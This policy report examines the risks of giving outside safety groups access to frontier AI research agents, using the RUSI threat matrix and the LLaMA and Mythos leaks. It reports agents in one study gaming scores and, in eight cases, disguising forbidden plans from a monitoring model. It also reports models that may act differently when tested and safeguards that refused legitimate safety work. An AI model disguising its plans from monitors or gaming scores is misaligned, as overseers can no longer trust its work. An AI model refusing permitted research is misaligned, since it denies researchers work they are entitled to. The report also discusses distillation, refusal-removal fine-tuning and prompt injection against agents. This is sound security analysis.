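# Vetting and misuse risk when outside groups receive powerful AI research agents

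## What outside groups would receive and what could go wrong

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, own the most capable AI models, and most people can use those models only through the companies' servers. Much of the research on whether the models are safe happens elsewhere, at evaluators such as METR, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in universities, and among independent researchers. These outside groups have usually had older or more restricted models than the companies' own staff. This mattered less when models were mainly something to test. Now that models also do research, a group without the best model can't use it for research or test it.

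Outside groups therefore want the systems that laboratory staff use. Developers and governments have security reasons to hesitate, and the strength of those reasons depends on exactly what the groups would receive.

### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent plans and carries out research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, over hours or days with little supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic described agents that worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and iterated, and according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* they outperformed human researchers.

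A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a practical task in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each team of agents tried to train a known bad habit out of a small language model. The ten habits were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

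Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its top choice before it had any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that touched benchmark data or took training data from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, a separate evaluator scored it, and the agent shared the score and code so the other four could build on them. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours.

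The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For a benchmark *b*,

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

so 0 means no change from the untrained model and 1 means a perfect result. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on one test and 0.2 on another gets 0.4; one that closes 0.8 and 0 gets nothing. An agent could not win by fixing a single test, and the evaluator threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

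The agents found working methods for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best agent method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of search, outperformed the best human method.

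That comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method beat the best human method by only 20%. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. The prices may matter more to a small nonprofit. An agent's use of the model costs about $4 an hour, not counting chips for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

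All ten problems had a score that agents could try to improve, but much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks which are hard to supervise, agents can produce compelling work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident. By late 2026, agents could demonstrably do alignment research quickly and cheaply, but only of a bounded kind.

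### Using a model and studying one

Outside groups could receive two kinds of access. Use access lets a group have an agent do the group's own research. Study access lets it examine or test the model itself, which may include the model's internals or versions without safeguards. For example, a team needs use access to have Claude stop a small model from deceiving, but study access to find out whether Claude itself deceives.

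Most of the special arrangements of earlier years were of the second sort. The forum post *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists what laboratories could share: early access, fine-tuning (further training on the researcher's own data), models trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse, and activations (the numbers inside a model as it computes). OpenAI had given a few safety researchers GPT-4 before its release and had let some academics fine-tune it. Later, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* programme, which took applications until January 2025, invited outsiders to build evaluations and controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed researchers about their needs, which varied greatly by field. Their guiding idea was to give each project the least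 access it needs, so that research can proceed while dangerous capabilities spread as little as possible.

An organisation can have permission to study powerful models without permission to use them for its own work. METR has stated that OpenAI let it evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. That is deep study access, but it does not show whether METR's staff may use the best internal models for their own projects.

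The security problems differ too. Study access often means a few people, a limited period, and a model with its protections off. Use access can leave the protections on, but it involves heavy traffic for months on end, and every answer leaves the developer's premises. (The depth of access matters as well, and the RUSI threat table in the next section grades it.)

### The case for access

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2026, makes the fullest argument that outside groups need use access, and need it soon. Nardo calls the difference between what laboratory employees can use and what outside safety researchers can use the "model access gap". Nardo expects outside groups to have billions of dollars to spend during the most important period of AI development, and AI labour to be the best thing to spend it on. If the models on sale trail the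 internal ones by three to six months, that money buys much less, so closing the gap might be worth more than a tenfold increase in the groups' staff.

One reply adds that most good safety researchers will be outside the leading company when their work matters most, if only because most of them work elsewhere, including at companies that will end up behind.

Nardo names five things that could open the gap: developers could never release the best models, release them late, restrict them with safeguards, price them out of reach, or withhold the means of tuning them. Nardo thought it plausible, at perhaps 10%, that the mid-2026 generation would be the last on general sale. A commenter doubted this and asked how the companies would keep their revenue growing. So far the commenter looks right, since a late-2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall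 behind*, described a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, as the leading public one. Nardo was relaxed about safeguards, but several commenters disagreed from experience, reporting that cyber safeguards had obstructed their safety work and that Claude Fable 5 refused some requests about AI development.

Nardo gives numbers for only one cause of the gap, delay. Let U(t) be the speed-up in software research that the best internal model provides at time t. A group that is δ months behind gets U(t − δ), so the gap is the ratio U(t) / U(t − δ). If U grows exponentially, the ratio stays constant, and a three-month delay produces the same gap in any year. If U grows faster than exponentially, the ratio rises over time. Nardo takes values from the AI Futures model, which forecasts AI progress. The last column here is calculated from those values by division.

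| Date | Inside the laboratory | Three months behind | Six months behind | Ratio at three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× (marked uncertain) | 1.5× (marked uncertain) | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 |

In the middle row, the laboratory has an 84-fold speed-up, so it does in one month what would take seven years without AI. Outsiders three months behind have the model of November 2028 and a 9-fold speed-up, so they do nine months of work in a month. Outsiders six months behind do a little over three. The outsiders are still much faster than they were in 2028, but they have lost ground relative to the laboratory whose work they are supposed to check. By May 2029, the same three-month delay makes them 20 times slower than the laboratory.

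Nardo warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because outside groups will concentrate on fields where AI helps less than it does in software research. The table's entries are also a model's forecasts for 2028 and 2029, and nobody has observed speed-ups of that size. Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, and Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only in long runs, which would slow even the best-equipped agent. If progress does accelerate, the direction of the argument still holds, but the figures of 84 and 9 are much less reliable.

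### Three ways access could cause harm

The case for access includes little about its downsides. The forum's index page for the topic, *Third-party model access*, lists the downsides of equal access and their remedies as an open question. There are three main downsides, and each can be described by who is involved, how it happens and what results.

Capabilities may leak to a rival company or a foreign laboratory, and carelessness by the outside group may be enough to cause it. If the group holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer. If the group only sends requests to the developer's servers, the thief can steal its access keys, or collect the agent's answers and train another model on them. Training on those answers, called distillation, passes on some of the original model's abilities. Tom's Hardware reports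 that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. In each case, someone ends up with a capable model, or a partial imitation of one, that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw.

Someone in the group may also use an agent for capabilities or weapons work, through an ordinary request. The agents in the August study improved scores on whatever benchmarks the researchers gave them, and their loop of proposing, training and scoring is not specific to safety. If the benchmarks tested coding or hacking skill, the same loop would search for ways to make a model better at those. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but they did have Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released.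 An agent can therefore usefully train a model more capable than itself. Anthropic has also published the software that organises the agents, so the scarce part is the model, which use access supplies.

People with good intentions can also cause harm. A safety researcher may want a more capable test model for good reasons, but once the recipe is public, it works just as well for others. Much AI safety research is dual-use, meaning that its methods can serve both protective and harmful ends. Agents can also misbehave on their own. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged model to try to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

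Finally, a hostile person or state may infiltrate a group. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, get someone hired under a false identity, or take over an honest employee's account. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for harm done by or through a person with legitimate access. The result is again a leak or a misused agent, but the requests come from an approved account. In the discussion under Nardo's post, one participant suggested that evaluators might have reason to keep quiet about any special access, since hackers and spies would want their keys.

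One commenter reasons that a modest programme need not raise the total risk much if the outsiders with access number a fifth of the employees with access. The commenter also expects developers to prepare for adversaries who obtain an employee's level of access, and those defences would cover outsiders too. The estimate holds if an outsider is about as hard to compromise as an employee. That may be true of evaluators that already handle unreleased models, but it is much less likely for a three-person nonprofit or an independent researcher with a laptop. Nardo's list of candidates is deliberately broad and includes government institutes, academic laboratories and theorists.

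### Marginal risk and open-weight models

An adversary who is refused access can still download an open-weight model, run it on private machines and remove its safeguards. The danger of granting access is therefore best measured as marginal risk, meaning what an adversary gains beyond what is openly available, and for how long. OpenAI applied a version of this test in its early access programme when it asked for demonstrations of harm that widely used models could not already produce.

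How long depends on how far open-weight models lag the closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general capability index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag at 93 days on 3 December for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

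The lag looks longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from short, specific tasks, where the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The high end comes from long simulated attacks against whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of those tests. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

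These figures may be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Its private-benchmark figures may overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade them. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and defences against distillation take effect.

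A lag of four months means that today's best open model equals a closed model from four months ago. To judge the risk from a leak, however, we need to know when open models will match the leaked model, and the wait may be longer if that model is an unusually large advance. UK AISI similarly says that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made on its cyber tests in April 2026. It also says that its cyber figures support no inference about other capabilities. None of the estimates above measures the lag in AI research or in biology, which would be the most useful to know before giving research agents to outside groups.

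Access controls still matter because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. However, not every harmful act by someone with access counts against the access, because open-weight models already make some of those acts possible. Epoch AI researchers reported in October, in work listed on the organisation's *Open-weight models* page, that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants only that has no need to infiltrate a safety group, and would risk being caught by using an account that a developer monitors.

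If rapid acceleration is a reason to give outside groups access, Nardo's table implies that it also makes a leak more harmful. Suppose a spy joins a group that has the best internal model in February 2029. Without that access, the spy's employer would rely on open-weight models perhaps four months behind the public ones, which are themselves three months behind the internal ones. Access would raise the employer's speed-up from less than 3.3-fold, the level at a seven-month delay, to 84-fold, a gain of more than 25 times. The honest group would gain a factor of about 9 over the public models. In June 2028, the same calculation gives the spy's employer a factor of about two.

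How long the harm lasts also depends on what the adversary obtains. A developer can close a stolen account, and open models will eventually match what the account offered, but an adversary can keep a copy of the weights or a weapon design permanently.

### Three kinds of control

A know-your-customer check verifies who a user is, whom they work for and what they intend to do, before and during access. Banks use the same term for vetting account holders. The check can keep out strangers and people with false papers, but it is much less useful against an approved researcher with a clean record who later changes sides.

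Under tiered access, users who pass stricter checks get more capable or less restricted versions of a system. The restrictions are often enforced by a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. In July 2026, participants in the discussion of Nardo's post mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that relaxed such limits for cyber work, but one participant knew of no equivalent for AI research.

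A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where a researcher can run approved work on a model but cannot copy the model. It suits study access best, since it could let an outsider examine a model's internals while the weights stay inside it. Someone still has to decide which work to approve and which results may leave the enclave.

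## RUSI's threat table for outside access

A developer choosing among identity checks, tiers and enclaves needs to know which kind of access exposes it to which kind of harm. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a table meant to show this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The table lists the kinds of access an outside evaluator might receive and the ways each could go wrong, and rates the combinations.

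The table was developed through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy researchers. Google supported the project, and the membership list in RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* includes staff from Google, Google DeepMind, METR and the security company Irregular. The paper covers access to closed models by private evaluators and independent researchers. It leaves out governments and open-weight models.

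### Three levels of access

The RUSI paper adopts the three levels of access that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed in January 2026 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, an evaluator sends requests, reads the answers and gets basic documentation. This is enough to find obvious problems, such as a known jailbreak that still works. But nobody can try every prompt, so a clean result may only mean that the evaluator missed the right one. Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

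AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals and permission to fine-tune it. The partial view includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Evaluators can use these to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer directly, even if it is rare. At AL1, they would need about 10,000 queries to expect to see an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has taught the model to withhold, so evaluators can better estimate the worst it could do.

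AL3, or white-box access, gives an evaluator full access to the model's weights, activations, training data and the developer's internal documentation. The evaluator can look for internal signs of deception, alter the model's internal states to see what changes, and find abilities that never appear in its answers. AL3 also offers the best chance of catching a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. The evidence for these benefits comes from open-weight models because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

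The RUSI version of the scale differs from the original in ways that matter for security. In the original, AL1 already includes the model's raw reasoning traces, versions never trained to refuse, and a switch that turns off the safeguard classifiers. Hurel and colleagues describe AL1 as little more than ordinary queries and move the raw traces up to AL2. The original AL3 covers activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust a model in training), which a developer can supply through an interface without releasing the weights. The RUSI paper lists access to the weights themselves at AL3. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree to "AL3" when one means access through an interface and the other means access to the weights.

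### The argument for deeper access

Charnock and colleagues argue that shallow access leads evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities and sometimes to overestimate them. Evaluators with more access can rerun tests, tell whether a model refused or failed, and check the developer's claims against its own results. Evaluators also need time, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since log-probabilities give a reliable result from fewer samples. There is no good substitute for deeper access when looking for backdoors, which remain very hard to detect from outside even with the full training data.

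Experts at a RUSI event on 12 May gave a further reason, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. They worried that models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. If so, a model's answers are weaker evidence than they used to be, and evaluators may need to see its raw reasoning and internal states.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could ask a version without refusals for help with a cyberattack. Someone who tests models for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, and the developer's staff have to supervise the access. The remedies they propose come mostly from other industries: temporary accounts, audit logs, non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms.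 They conclude that AL2 is already feasible and "unlikely to pose significant security risks".

The European Union has gone some way towards requiring such access. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose whether to sign, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that the Act's duties for these models would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

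Once a model is on the market, a company that has signed the Code must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning traces where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may apply stricter criteria and security measures to the less guarded version. It may not train on the evaluators' work without permission, or retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, including one against using the access for anything that seriously endangers public safety. Except in unusual cases, it can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. It must also tell the EU's AI Office what access it gave the outside evaluators who assessed the model for its safety report. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate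 for most of those assessments.

The Code exempts models that are about as safe as one already assessed, and it does not define "adequate". After the June 2026 order against two Claude models, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* still found no shared understanding of what sufficient access means. The larger problem for the outside groups in Nardo's argument is that the Code's guarantee covers models on sale and the people who evaluate them, and gives nobody the right to use a company's best internal model for research.

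### Seven risks and one outcome

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model, including its training methods and data, to build a similar one. The paper's example is a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. Model manipulation means changing the model, for instance by poisoning its training data or inserting a backdoor.

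Safety bypass covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. A jailbreak ends with the session and leaves the model unchanged, unlike manipulation, which alters the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

The remaining categories are familiar computer security problems. Accidental exposure is a leak caused by error, as when Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers and it leaked more widely. Credential compromise means an attacker obtains an evaluator's login. Access persistence means someone exploits access that continued past its agreed end. The paper treats the last two as cross-cutting because either can enable other harms.

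These failures can lead to weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause real-world harm. The paper's example is a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate break-ins that potentially affected at least 17 organisations.

### The ratings

The Access–Risk Matrix has eight rows for kinds of access. The four below matter most for research groups. A dash means the authors considered the combination not applicable.

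| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Agent tools and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | – |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | – |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
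| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High | – |

The other rows cover configuration settings, training data, evaluation results and computing infrastructure. Training data rates high for capability reconstruction and accidental exposure, and infrastructure rates high for credential compromise and access persistence. The authors consider permission to change the internals the riskiest kind of access overall.

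A high rating means that the access is the main means of attack and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access helps but isn't the main means, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. RUSI calls these severity levels, but they measure how much the access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do.

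### The controls

The paper proposes technical measures, procedures and contract terms for each risk. Developers are responsible for the technical measures. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for the rest, with one exception marked in the table.

| Risk | Technical measures | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, enclaves, no export of data | Staff screening, session logs, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
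| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns (developer alone) | Non-compete clauses, ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting of the outside group | Report of dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours, legal protection for good-faith research |
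| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, data-loss prevention | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys, multifactor login, minimum privileges | Security training, monitoring for anomalies | Notice of breaches, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular checks, offboarding | End dates, search for dormant accounts |

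Model manipulation has no row, although it is one of the four threats rated high for fine-tuning. The paper also assigns no controls to evaluators, even though some of the most likely failures, such as a careless employee or an unencrypted laptop, would happen on their premises. It does not estimate what the controls would cost, which would matter most to the smallest groups.

### Six months of fine-tuning

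Suppose a five-person nonprofit wants to know whether harmless-looking training data can remove a model's refusals. A developer lets the group fine-tune a closed model on its own servers for six months. Two columns of the matrix apply, because the group has to both fine-tune the model and query the tuned version.

Before work starts, the developer vets the group's staff, assesses its security and issues hardware keys. The group then uploads its first data. The matrix rates manipulation as high here, since a hostile member could plant a backdoor. But by the paper's definition, manipulation is dangerous because later users get the altered model. If the developer keeps the tuned copy apart from the public one, a backdoor harms only the group. Isolated fine-tuning, which the paper lists as a control against safety bypass, would remove most of this risk.

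In the third month the experiment works, and the tuned model answers questions that the original refused. RUSI's table rates both safety bypass and weaponisation high for fine-tuning, and those ratings seem right here. The group set out to produce a bypass, so the developer can't prevent one without preventing the research. The developer can restrict who queries the tuned copy, log what they ask, and require the group to report any dangerous ability within the agreed number of hours. If a member secretly asks the tuned copy for working malware, the vetting has already failed, and the developer may find the request in the logs only after the member has the answer.

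The group now also has a method for removing refusals, perhaps stored on someone's laptop. The matrix rates accidental exposure as medium, but a leak of this method may be the most serious one in the example. Expiring an account doesn't retrieve a stolen file, and Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning data and bypass methods could help others misuse a model.

RUSI's table rates model theft as a medium risk, partly because someone who can change a model's weights might also be able to copy them. Under the access discussed here, the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a thief would have to collect the model's answers and train another model on them, as any customer could. The table also rates credential compromise as medium. A phishing email might capture a password, but the thief would still need the hardware key.

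The access should end in the seventh month. The paper rates persistence high, and automatic expiry disables the credentials even if everyone forgets the date, but the tuned copy may still be on the server. The paper's controls against persistence cover accounts and credentials, so the developer would have to remember separately to delete the copy.

The matrix is a good checklist for this case, but it isn't enough for the developer to decide whether to grant access. Its ratings would be the same whether access lasted six days or six months, and whether the model was last year's or unreleased. It also has no second rating for the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

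Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant risks, while the RUSI matrix gives fine-tuning four high ratings. They differ partly because the RUSI row combines tuning through an interface with direct editing of weights and safety controls, which is far more dangerous. In the nonprofit example, the high ratings for manipulation and persistence look too severe, but those for safety bypass and weaponisation do not, and Charnock and colleagues seem too relaxed about these last two risks.

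### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and published incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Nobody has counted how many evaluators received fine-tuning access and how many of them caused harm.

The paper gives a real case for each category, but only one, the LLaMA leak, involved a model given to outside researchers. The criminal in the Claude Code case was using a commercial product. The manipulation example, WormGPT, is a criminal chatbot built on an open model, so its maker didn't need anyone's permission. For access persistence, the paper cites an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. This was a settings error and didn't involve an expired account, and there is no evidence of malicious use.

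The citations in RUSI's matrix are meant to show how strong the evidence is for each risk. By that standard, the columns for credential compromise and access persistence are the weakest, since neither contains a citation. Both risks are plausible and familiar from ordinary computer security, but the three high ratings for persistence in the full matrix rest on general reasoning.

A more basic problem is that the matrix doesn't measure marginal risk. It rates queries as high for safety bypass because nobody can jailbreak a model without sending it a prompt. But every paying customer can send prompts, so giving a safety group ordinary access to a model on sale adds almost nothing to that risk. The danger increases when the group gets an unreleased model or one with fewer safeguards, and the matrix has no column for either. The EU Code handles this better by exempting a model from the security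 commitments if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data from real access agreements and use it to revise the ratings. Until then, the table is more useful for identifying risks than for ranking them.

### When the group uses an agent

The RUSI paper concerns evaluators who study a model. A group with use access would instead have an AI research agent run its experiments. Some of the risks would shrink because the group would not need to see or change the model's internals. Only the table's columns for queries and agent tools would apply, and these contain just two high ratings. By the paper's ratings, use access looks safer than fine-tuning.

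Part of that apparent safety comes from two blanks in the tools column. The matrix treats weaponisation as not applicable to agent tools, although the paper's example of weaponisation is a criminal who used a coding agent to run attacks. It also leaves out credential compromise, even though an earlier table in the paper links agent tools to that risk and lists login tokens among what this access provides. An agent that searches the web while holding a group's login tokens is an obvious target for prompt injection.

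RUSI's threat table has no category for turning an agent to capabilities work. Suppose a member of an approved group tells the agent to improve a rival company's coding model. The agent doesn't copy its own weights, reveal how its developer trained it or break any safeguard, and a better coding model isn't a weapon. The closest category is capability reconstruction, but that means rebuilding the developer's model from knowledge of how the developer made it, whereas here the agent is doing the work of improving another company's model.

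The paper also covers only harm that people cause or make worse, and sets aside models that misbehave on their own. That limit is reasonable for a supervised test lasting a few days. It is less reasonable for an agent that works for days with little oversight, as the disguised plans in the August study by Chen and colleagues showed. Hurel and colleagues expect agents to introduce risks that the paper's categories don't fully capture.

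Several of the proposed controls assume a short, well-defined test, where a developer can limit the interface to an agreed evaluation and investigate queries that don't fit. This is harder in open-ended research, where the agent chooses each experiment based on the last result and heavy, varied traffic is normal. A spy collecting answers for distillation could look much like a busy research group. A ban on collecting such data is also hard to enforce, because honest researchers keep their transcripts to check the agent's work. One workable substitute is a monitor inside the research setup, like the one in the August study, but it would have to run where the group can't switch it off.

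Hardware keys, automatic expiry and breach notification work as well for an agent's account as for an evaluator's. But they protect the account from outsiders, and a group member who misuses the agent already has a valid key.

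## Two leaks from restricted releases

In the leak that the RUSI paper describes, LLaMA's weights got out after Meta released the model to approved researchers. In a second leak, in April 2026, a private group used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations. Anthropic kept the weights but lost control over who could use the model.

### LLaMA, February 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) had slowed progress on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta offered researchers four models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights), under a noncommercial research licence.

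Researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories anywhere in the world could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants could download the weights and run them on their own machines. The Verge, in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, compared the package to an unfurnished apartment block, because nobody had tuned the models for conversation and setting one up took technical skill. Even so, this was white-box access (AL3), with no enclave and no way for Meta to see what people did with the models.

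On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked copy with Meta's official one and that the two matched. When Vice asked about the leak for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny it and said that some people had tried to get around the approval process. That statement leaves open whether an approved researcher passed the files on or someone obtained them under a false pretext.

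In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators thought Meta should have known the weights would spread. They wrote that its vetting seemed minimal, that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks, and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

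The senators also complained that Meta had done little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. LLaMA complied when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. But the senators did not oppose open research, and they accepted that outside experts with full access to a model can find and fix faults. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, experts still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI while Congress was considering how to regulate the technology.

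For anyone who runs an access programme, the senators' two most important questions were how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there. Stricter criteria might have kept out some careless or dishonest applicants. But nothing technical stopped an approved researcher from copying the files, so one bad approval was enough to cause a leak. If Meta had kept the model on its own servers, a bad approval would have given access only to that applicant.

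### Why Meta could not withdraw LLaMA

Meta tried to remove the leaked models by sending copyright takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. But the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Other users put the models on ordinary websites.

The leaked models also became easier to run. In The Verge's article, Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, said computing power was the main obstacle, since most people did not own the hardware for the largest version. Soon afterwards, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, one user got that version running on a single high-end chip, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop.

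Much of the harm from the takedowns fell on honest researchers. A Stanford team built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, though anonymous downloaders had no reason to wait. Biderman expected the leak to damage trust between companies and academics and make companies more reluctant to share, but Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research.

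It is hard to show that the leak did much harm. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of such warnings, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without any documented cases. The senators cited false and troubling answers from Alpaca, but that was a Stanford model rather than a product of the leak. They also cited people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which is a minor harm at most. One engineer turned a LLaMA model into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but he said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately, in which case he could have built it without the leak.

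Anyone who kept a copy of LLaMA from 2023 still has it, but better free models have long been available. Meta was fortunate that the model was fairly weak, because the company had no control that would have limited the damage from a stronger one.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits for such flaws. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it offered such a model widely, and in the meantime it wanted to give defenders a head start.

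It therefore limited the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members sent requests to servers run by Anthropic or large cloud companies, so they did not need a copy of the weights.

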